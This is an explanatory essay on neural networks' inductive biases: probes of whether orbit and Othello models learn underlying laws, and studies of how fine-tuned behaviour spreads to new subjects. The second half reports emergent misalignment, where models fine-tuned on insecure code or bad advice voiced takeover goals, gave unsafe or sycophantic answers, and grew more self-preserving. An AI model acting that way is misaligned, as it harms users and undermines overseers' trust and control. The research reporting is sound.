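In the experiments on combining visual attributes, the training labels indicated which attributes mattered. A model that learns only to predict what comes next has no such labels. It may predict well because it has learned the hidden quantities that produce its data, or because it has learned other regularities that are good enough for prediction. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems Kepler's description doesn't cover. Vafa and colleagues developed a test, the inductive bias probe, for whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them.

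### Many small datasets

The tester first proposes a description of the hidden state behind the data, which the paper calls a world model. In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the board that the moves so far have produced. The test then has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with these labels.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on this dataset.
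3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a new copy.

The labels of the states in the small dataset say nothing about the labels of other states, so measuring accuracy would make little sense. The probe instead checks whether the predictions group inputs in the same way as the proposed states do. It uses two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

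D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures the bias towards respecting state, and D-IB the bias towards distinguishing it.

Suppose an agent stands on a line with two positions. It starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The training set has two examples: "stay", which ends at position 1 and has the label y₁, and "right", which ends at position 2 and has the label y₂. There are four possible datasets, because each label can be 0 or 1. The table shows what four learners predict for four new inputs, and their scores over all four datasets:

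| Learner | stay, stay (position 1) | right, left (position 1) | right, stay (position 2) | stay, right (position 2) | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | y₁ | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by whether the last move was "stay" | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ | y₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each input | random | random | random | random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

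The first two learners both fit the training examples perfectly. The second gives the two inputs at position 1 the same prediction only when y₁ = y₂, which is true of half the datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5. An input at position 1 can be paired with one at position 2 in four ways. The second learner's predictions always agree for two of these pairs and agree half the time for the other two, so the average agreement is 0.75 and its D-IB is 0.25.

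Even the ideal learner has a D-IB of only 0.5, because half the datasets give both positions the same label. Vafa and colleagues so rescaled both scores that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the toy case, this means doubling D-IB and replacing R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1. The coin-flipper then has an R-IB of 0 but a perfect D-IB of 1. A high D-IB therefore means little unless R-IB is high too.

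Requiring identical predictions would be too strict for continuous quantities such as speed, so a more general version of the probe measures how well the model's output for one input predicts its output for another across all the small datasets. It compares the result with that of an oracle, a learner that receives the true state directly.

### Ten million solar systems

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with one sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the position of every body at regular intervals of either a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions, or 20 billion tokens.

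On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

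They then tested the law of gravitation itself, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the planets of our solar system with 1% of the true forces as labels, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. A simple oracle predicted them well from the same amount of data by copying the forces from the most similar known states.

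In a larger version, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions implied. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

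We think the safer conclusion is that no single simple law describes the model's predictions, not that the model applies five different laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, the formula will reflect chance features of the sample.

In the test on our solar system, the model did not need to know the planets' masses, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which cancels the masses. Without this rescaling, the model might have failed only because it could not have known the masses. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its own mass, so m₁ can hardly be inferred from its trajectory. Vafa and colleagues also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The results were nearly identical, and the implied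 law was again wrong.

A smaller experiment gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them. The models had to predict the values at the other positions without being told what the values represented. Most of their predictions were poor. This is limited evidence about current language models, since these three date from 2025 and the experiment covered only five solar systems.

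### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on two problems whose states are easier to list. The first is the toy case's line of up to five positions, which they call a lattice. The second is the game Othello. For Othello, the networks trained on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves.

After pretraining, each network's most probable next move was legal every time on the five-position lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The probe's baseline was networks of the same designs, fine-tuned from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The table gives the rescaled scores, first for the untrained network and then for the pretrained one. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like recurrent networks, carry an internal state from one token to the next.

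| Design | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

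On the lattice, pretraining made every design better at treating inputs in the same position alike, though none scored close to 1 and the transformer did worst. Scores were high with only two positions and fell as positions were added.

In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB in all five designs. The drop is less bad than it looks for some of them, such as the recurrent network, whose untrained version, with scores of 0.23 and 0.99, behaved much like the coin-flipper.

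The transformer's results are harder to explain, because its untrained version had the same R-IB as the pretrained one and a higher D-IB. This may be partly because tiles never leave an Othello board, so two games can reach the same board only if they have filled the same squares. A network that mostly ignored move order would therefore give equal boards similar predictions without having learned any of the rules. If this explanation is right, the untrained transformer's score reflects its design and the choice of test games.

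### Do the scores predict transfer?

If the probe measures something useful, models with better scores should learn new tasks about the board more easily. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned all ten Othello networks on three such tasks, such as whether the board had more black or white tiles. They combined the two scores into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and reported that it correlated with performance on the new tasks at 0.46 to 0.97. They concluded that models with a stronger bias towards the board transfer better.

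But the published correlations have no signs. When we recalculated them from the published scores of all ten networks, we matched all six values to within 0.01, but in the opposite direction from the claim: networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. Much of this is due to the untrained recurrent network. Its near-random predictions give it a ratio of about 23, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 for the others, and it was among the worst at every task. But the correlation with accuracy is also negative among the five pretrained networks alone, at about −0.6 to −0.7.

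The combined ratio is not a good predictor of accuracy, but R-IB alone does better. Across the ten networks, R-IB correlates positively with accuracy on all three tasks, at about 0.5 to 0.8. This is some evidence that respecting state goes with better transfer.

Pretraining helped with every task in every design. For instance, it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles from 75% to 96%. The pretrained networks had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even though their extrapolations from small datasets did not follow it closely.

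### Grouping by legal next moves

Many different Othello boards allow the same next moves. A network that only has to predict a legal move can treat such boards alike at that step without making errors. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board.

To measure this tendency, they split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal next moves and one for pairs with different legal next moves. On the five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same three legal moves, while each end position has only two.

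| Design | Lattice, same moves | Lattice, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at distinguishing states with the same legal moves than states with different ones. The networks in effect sorted states into kinds by their legal next moves, and extended a new label more readily within a kind than outside it. This sorting was only partial, since the scores for distinguishing states with the same moves were well above zero.

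Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this bias to the training signal. They retrained an Othello transformer and divided each update of its weights into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move. One indirect part arises because later predictions can use what the network computed earlier, and the other because the same weights process every point in the game.

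The direct part clearly helped the network represent squares that affect which moves are legal next, but its effect on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero. The network still learned about those squares from the indirect parts, but less reliably. This suggests that a forecaster could predict some of a model's groupings from the training objective, by asking which distinctions are needed for the next prediction.

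A model with such groupings may still represent the state accurately. Earlier researchers had read the Othello board from a transformer's internal activity, and *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that this finding has held up across architectures.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) makes the same point about a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa et al. (2024) had reconstructed a street map from routes the model generated, found it full of impossible streets, and concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann and colleagues instead examined the model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the part that encoded the location, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new location.

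The model also grouped intersections by their legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this makes it more robust, because if it confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal. It failed mostly on long routes that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. On these routes, its signal for the current location was weak, and similar intersections interfered. Strengthening that signal raised the share of routes without an impossible turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

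This is good evidence that a model can produce bad routes even when its map is accurate. It is weaker evidence against the inductive bias probe, because Beckmann and colleagues did not test how their model extends new labels. A model with an accurate map could still generalise a new fact about one intersection to all intersections with the same turns.

### What it takes to get ellipses or forces

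*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed and found three changes that led small transformers to represent recognisable physics. Each change adds an inductive bias.

The first is spatial smoothness. Dividing a coordinate into 7,000 bins turns positions into arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues took the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to recover each bin's true coordinate from the model's internal representation of that bin. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points in these representations.

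They studied the problem in a simpler setting, in which transformers predicted one-dimensional waves. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins helps, but makes positions less precise. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start.

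The second bias, stability, deals with a problem that plain coordinates create. When the model predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, models using coordinates predicted orbits better than models using bins at every training-set size tested. Without noise, the coordinate models could do worse when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

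These two changes produced a model of ellipses rather than forces. The third bias, temporal locality, limits how far back the model can look. Newton's law makes this natural because, for short time steps, one can calculate the next position from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. A straight line would next take it to (1.020, 0.199). The correction is −1 × 0.2² = −0.04 in the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the true next position to three decimal places. A model given only two positions needs this correction, so it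 has to compute something equivalent to the force.

A model that sees a hundred positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. To find out which method a model used, Liu and colleagues tried to read both sets of quantities from its internal activity with linear functions:

| Positions the model can see | R² for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation | R² for the force |
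|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Between these extremes, the models changed gradually from one description to the other. The models with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing between the models by prediction error alone would therefore favour those that fit ellipses.

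### Refutation or support

The title of Liu's blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws? They learn Kepler's laws!*, sounds like a refutation. The post also argues that a good model of the world need not contain Newtonian physics, since people can predict the flight of a ball without solving equations.

Liu and colleagues show that transformers can represent forces with some kinds of training. This refutes a broad reading of the earlier result, but Vafa and colleagues had not claimed that transformers could never do so. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether models had yet moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they could.

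The two studies largely agree on the narrower claim that accurate prediction doesn't determine which description a model acquires. Models with long and short contexts can both predict orbits while representing different quantities. Biases that had little to do with gravity determined which description the models acquired. As with the built-in symmetries discussed earlier, the designer doesn't have to supply the law, but the designer's choices affect which law the network learns.

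How minimal these biases are is debatable. Smoothness and stability would make sense for almost any physical quantity. A context of two positions is more specific, because it reflects the knowledge that two are enough. They are enough here only because every sun in the new experiment has the same mass. In the original data, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, so a model would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the sun pulls. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would not know the right number in advance, and choosing it by prediction error would lead them to a longer context.

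The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that a linear function can read the force from a model's activity, but did not fine-tune the model on small datasets to test whether it extends new labels by force. The taxi model shows that a model can contain a quantity and still fail to use it reliably. With the sun's mass fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as input. An R² of 0.9 may therefore show little more than that the model encodes the planet's position. The rise to 0.999 is stronger evidence that it represents the force. Running the inductive bias probe on the models with contexts of 2 and 100 would be the most direct way to settle whether they also generalise differently.

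### A probe needs a proposed state

The user of the probe has to choose which states to test, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy case, the learner that goes by the last move scores badly when the proposed state is the agent's position, but it would score perfectly if the proposed state were the last move. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't generalise by the proposed state, but its generalisations may still have some other structure. Testers can try a second description when the first fails, as in the tests on legal next moves, but only if they can think of one.

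For orbits, even a well-chosen state would not let R-IB and D-IB distinguish a model that uses Newton's laws from one that uses Kepler's. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Two inputs therefore share a Newtonian state exactly when they share a Keplerian one. The general version of the probe can distinguish the two models, but only because the tester also chooses which functions of the state count as simple. Vafa and colleagues chose linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. A model that represented orbits as ellipses might not favour these functions, and so might score badly even though it had an orderly description of every orbit. Neither study ran the probe with functions that are simple in terms of ellipses.

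This is Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" again, since what counts as a simple extrapolation depends on the vocabulary used to describe the data. Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the problem, because Liu and colleagues also had to decide in advance to look for ellipses and forces.

A developer who knows how a model will be used can partly avoid the problem. If the model will have to learn tasks about forces, the developer can fine-tune copies of it on small datasets from those tasks and measure how well the copies generalise to held-out cases, without first working out how the model represents an orbit. The results will help predict performance on similar tasks, but a new task may depend on a distinction that none of the tested tasks required.

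## Forecasting how fine-tuned behaviour spreads to new subjects

A developer who fine-tunes a language model on one subject usually expects its answers on other subjects to stay much the same. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts that the model then expressed a willingness to kill humans and a goal of taking over the world when answering unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer conflicts with human values, for example because it is harmful or deceptive.

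Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer as an example of the effect only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. The coherence condition rules out incoherent answers from models that fine-tuning has merely damaged. If a model trained on risky financial advice gives more of it when someone asks how to make a quick buck, that answer is excluded because the subject is not new.

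Emergent misalignment is a case of generalisation. A fine-tuning set of insecure programs fits the rules "write insecure code" and "give harmful answers to everything" equally well, so the model's inductive bias determines how far the behaviour spreads.

### Old names for birds

The same thing can happen with harmless data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the answer is a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through the data, the model also answered questions about other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

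The examples fit both a broad rule, on which the model answers everything as if in the 19th century, and a narrow rule, on which it does so only for birds. Both rules make the bird names equally probable, so the choice between them depends only on the model's prior. Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior favours the broad rule because GPT-4.1's pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers but nobody who speaks that way only about birds. Like Goodman's "grue", the narrow rule is easy to state but unlike anything the learner has found useful before.

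Earlier work on fine-tuning models with bad medical advice gives this explanation some support. It found that, for the same performance on the training data, a model needed larger weights to be misaligned only in medicine than to be misaligned broadly. But Betley and colleagues point out that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it, and they offer no general theory of which behaviours will spread.

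The difficulty of a forecast depends on what the forecaster has already measured. A forecaster who has measured how unsafe advice spreads from medicine to do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs in several models can try to predict the same spread in another model. Predicting the spread to a subject on which nobody has tested a fine-tuned model is harder, and predicting the side effects of training a behaviour that nobody has trained before is harder still.

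### Unsafe and sycophantic advice

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how the spread of two personas, their term for consistent patterns of behaviour, varies across models and training choices. In one example of the unsafe persona, a beginner asks which skateboard tricks to try first, and the answer recommends jumping down flights of stairs, "the bigger the better", without protective gear. In an example of the sycophantic persona, a user believes the right response to a competitor's legal threat is to send over all the company's confidential information, and the answer agrees enthusiastically.

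Mukherjee and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3, OLMo 3, Falcon Mamba (which is not a transformer) and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For the unsafe persona, they trained each model on either medicine or extreme sports, then tested it on both of these and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. For the sycophantic persona, they trained on either law or medicine, then tested on both of these and on finance, security and sport. This gives 18 pairs, each made up of a training subject and a new subject.

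They varied the learning rate by a factor of up to a million, so some runs hardly changed the model and others changed it a lot. With the larger Qwen model, they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it and several other settings. They used another language model to judge whether each answer showed the persona.

### Converting one rate into another

Write p_in for the share of answers that show the persona on the training subject, and p_out for the share on a new subject. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two rates approximately follow

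Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above the mean. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, called the probit transform, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, and 98% to about 2. Fitting a straight line to the transformed rates avoids predictions below 0% or above 100%, which a line fitted to the rates themselves could produce.

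The intercept α sets the level of the line and the slope β sets its steepness. For example, suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions, and assume that α is −0.5. With a slope of 0.63, the calculation is:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.84
2. −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.84 ≈ 0.03
3. Φ(0.03) ≈ 0.51

The model is therefore forecast to give unsafe answers to about 51% of questions on the new subject. With a slope of 0.37, the second step gives −0.19 and the forecast is about 43%. Both slopes were measured for the spread from medicine to DIY, one when training changed only the first three layers and the other when it changed only the last three. The intercept is invented, and in practice it can also differ between these two training setups.

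The same formula gives these forecasts for other starting rates:

| Unsafe answers on the training subject | New subject, slope 0.63 | New subject, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

If two ways of training have the same intercept, the one with the smaller slope spreads the behaviour less when the rate on the training subject is above 50%, but more when the rate is below 50%. Slopes alone are therefore not enough to tell which way of training spreads a behaviour less.

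A simple account, which is ours and not Mukherjee and colleagues', shows how such a line could arise. Suppose fine-tuning pushes a model towards unsafe answers with strength *s*, and the model answers a question unsafely if *s* exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds within a subject are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the share of unsafe answers is Φ((s − m)/σ). Combining this equation for the two subjects and eliminating *s* gives

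Φ⁻¹(p_out) = (m_in − m_out)/σ_out + (σ_in/σ_out) Φ⁻¹(p_in)

This is the formula above, with α as the first term and β as σ_in/σ_out. A negative α would mean that questions on the new subject are, on average, harder to push over their thresholds. More training would increase *s* and move the model along the line without changing the line.

As Mukherjee and colleagues explain, John Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 for image classification and other tasks where answers are right or wrong. After the probit transform, classifiers' accuracy on data like their training data and their accuracy on different data followed a line. Many changes to architecture and training moved classifiers along that line. The new result concerns how often a model behaves in a certain way, rather than how often it is right.

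### A new model on a calibrated pair of subjects

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a single line to all five models for each pair of subjects. In all 14 pairs in their main results, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates (R² ≥ 0.9). For the pair from medicine to DIY, it accounted for 97%.

These figures measure how well a line fits the same models it was fitted to. To test a forecast, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the left-out model's rates on the new subject from its rates on the training subject. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophantic answers but only 0.67 for unsafe ones. In 7 of the 50 tests with unsafe answers, R² was negative, which means the line predicted less accurately than guessing the left-out model's own average every time.

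The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so a moderate error can give a very low R² if the rates hardly change. In the worst case, spread from extreme sports to cooking in OLMo 3, R² was −6.81 although the typical error was 14 points. More importantly, OLMo 3's slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models, so a line fitted to those models would overestimate how quickly OLMo 3's unsafe answers spread.

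We think this is fairly good evidence that a developer can forecast a new model's behaviour on a calibrated pair of subjects, typically to within about 10 points. The evidence is stronger for sycophancy than for unsafe advice. All the models were fairly small, and the main fine-tuning runs used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would differ.

The forecast also depends on the definition of an unsafe answer. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY in two ways. They classified 25.4% as unsafe by their own criteria, but only 4.3% as misaligned by the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The rates on the two subjects followed a line under both sets of criteria, but a developer would have to use the same criteria to calibrate and apply the line.

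The forecast has limited practical use because a developer must first fine-tune the new model and measure its answers on the training subject. By then, the developer can usually ask the model some DIY questions too. The line is probably more useful for what it implies about training choices.

### Learning less or spreading less

If most training choices only move a model along the line, a developer can't use them to confine a behaviour to the subject it was trained on without also weakening it there. For the larger Qwen model, Mukherjee and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how training can change the weights. Neither changed the slope much. Across all the settings, the slopes for a given new subject differed by at most 0.13.

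In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in different patterns. They looked for runs that learned the financial advice better than another run but were less misaligned on general questions. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage was only about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

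*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* appears to conflict with this, since it reports that models master the training task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early can therefore keep the skill without the misalignment. Both results could be right, because the probit transform stretches the top of the scale, so a model that already looks fully trained can still move a long way along the line. With an intercept of −2 and a slope of 0.63, for example, a rise from 95% to 99.9% on the training subject would raise the rate on the new subject from 17% to 48%. Stopping at 95% would then avoid most of the spread while losing little of the trained skill. This is only an illustration, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not train their models on insecure code.

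### Training only some of the layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the choice of which layers to train did change the line for unsafe advice. They trained only three consecutive layers and kept the rest of the model fixed. The line's slope was smaller when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. The slope generally fell as the trained layers moved deeper into the model.

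Because a smaller slope doesn't always mean less spread, they also compared runs directly. They matched runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three, choosing pairs whose rates of unsafe answers on the training subject differed by at most 2 points. This gave 1,450 comparisons on new subjects:

| Comparisons | Share in which training the last layers spread less | Median difference in the rate on the new subject |
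|---|---|---|
| All 1,450 | 63% | −2 points |
| The 376 in which both runs were unsafe at least half the time on the training subject | 94% | −28 points |

Training only the last layers therefore made a large difference when a model had learned the behaviour well, and little otherwise. About three-quarters of the matched pairs came from the larger Qwen model, so there is less evidence for the other four models.

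The choice of layers made no comparable difference to sycophancy. Whichever layers were trained, sycophancy was about as frequent on a new subject as on the training subject. A developer who had tested the method only on unsafe advice could easily have expected it to work for sycophancy too.

Restricting training to the last layers may also limit generalisation that the developer wants. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then compared accuracy on ordinary test questions with accuracy on questions about other kinds of text or in other languages. The slopes between the two were again smaller when they trained later layers.

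Nobody has yet explained why depth matters. Later layers may contain less of what produces unsafe behaviour in general. To investigate this, Mukherjee and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added a pattern associated with unsafe answers to the model's internal activity, one layer at a time. This produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, and the slope did not fall steadily with depth. How easily a behaviour can be triggered at a layer therefore does not reliably predict how training that layer will spread it.

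### A new subject without calibration

Without measurements on a new subject, a developer has no line to apply. Emergent misalignment also varies a great deal between questions. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the average harmlessness score of a model trained on insecure code ranged from 74 to almost 100 out of 100, depending on the question. But a developer can predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

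To predict these differences, Zhang and colleagues used two Qwen models with 32 billion weights and trained them on risky financial advice or insecure code. Their method had three steps:

1. Give each test question to the model before the harmful fine-tuning, and record its internal activity.
2. Measure how strongly this activity points along each of 150 random directions.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score from these 150 numbers, and test it on questions left out of the fit.

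The predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation between questions. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, the predictions accounted for none of it. Activity from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions, predicted the scores about as well as activity from the finished assistant. Part of a question's susceptibility therefore seems to come from a prior learned in pretraining.

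The inputs to this forecast come from before the harmful fine-tuning, but fitting the regression also requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions from the same collection. A developer therefore can't use it to predict anything until they have trained and tested the model. The result is good evidence that the model's activity before fine-tuning contains relevant information, but weaker evidence that one could forecast the effect on a new subject.

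Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made a forecast that does not need those scores. They averaged the original model's internal activity over the prompts in the fine-tuning data, then measured how far the activity for each test question was from this average. The distance was

1 − cosine similarity

where the cosine similarity is 1 if two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate their answers to 822 questions from real users for harmfulness.

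After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of its answer averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that a more distant question always got a less harmful answer. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. This fits the projection rule of the linear network, where a new property spreads through overlap in hidden activity.

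The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances. For each model they also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the pattern too. With the medical, financial and sports datasets, the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended questions give a model more room for harmful answers. This was not true for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

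Distance did much worse at predicting how the answers changed when Li and colleagues reworded a question or added random tokens to the end of it. The correlations were between −0.23 and 0.07, although these edits could change the answers a lot. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier scores predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but it has the same limitation as Zhang and colleagues' regression.

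The format of the training data also matters, and a forecast based only on the data's topic would miss its effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice to programmers. Models trained on the advice versions became much more misaligned on general questions than models trained on the same content written as code.

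These results support a rough ranking of questions on a new subject by how much fine-tuning will affect them, but not a forecast of the rate itself. Two subjects equally far from the training data might still need different intercepts and slopes, and neither study tested whether activity before fine-tuning can predict those values.

The ranking is also evidence against the simpler forecast that fine-tuning on bad answers gives a model an evil character that shows up everywhere. When Li and colleagues instead instructed the original models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relation to distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is different from adopting a general evil persona. This does not rule out the explanation of the bird-name result, since Betley and colleagues did not assume that the model had taken on one coherent character. But it suggests that naming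 a persona is not enough to predict where a behaviour will appear.

### A new behaviour

Unsafe advice and sycophancy spread differently, so a line calibrated on one predicts the other poorly. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models trained on one subject showed a sycophantic character more strongly on new subjects than they showed an evil one. With a new behaviour, the developer must also predict which other behaviours will change.

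Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including cooperation, appetite for risk, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the change in all the others. They then compared several ways of predicting these side effects:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
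|---|---|
| Other models fine-tuned on the same trait | 0.71 |
| The same model's average change after fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| The same model when a prompt instructs it to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 from a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The best forecast requires someone to have already trained the same behaviour into another model, so it can't be used for a new behaviour. The average change after training on other traits can be used, but it gives much the same forecast for every new trait. It works fairly well because much of the change has little to do with the trait. For example, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards its pretrained version whatever the researchers trained it on.

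Prompting seems more useful to a developer because it takes little compute and is specific to the trait. However, only two of the three models could be tested this way, and predictions with a correlation of 0.58 can still be badly wrong. Some of the side effects would also have been hard to guess. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased their tendency towards self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait and model only once, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. They conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict".

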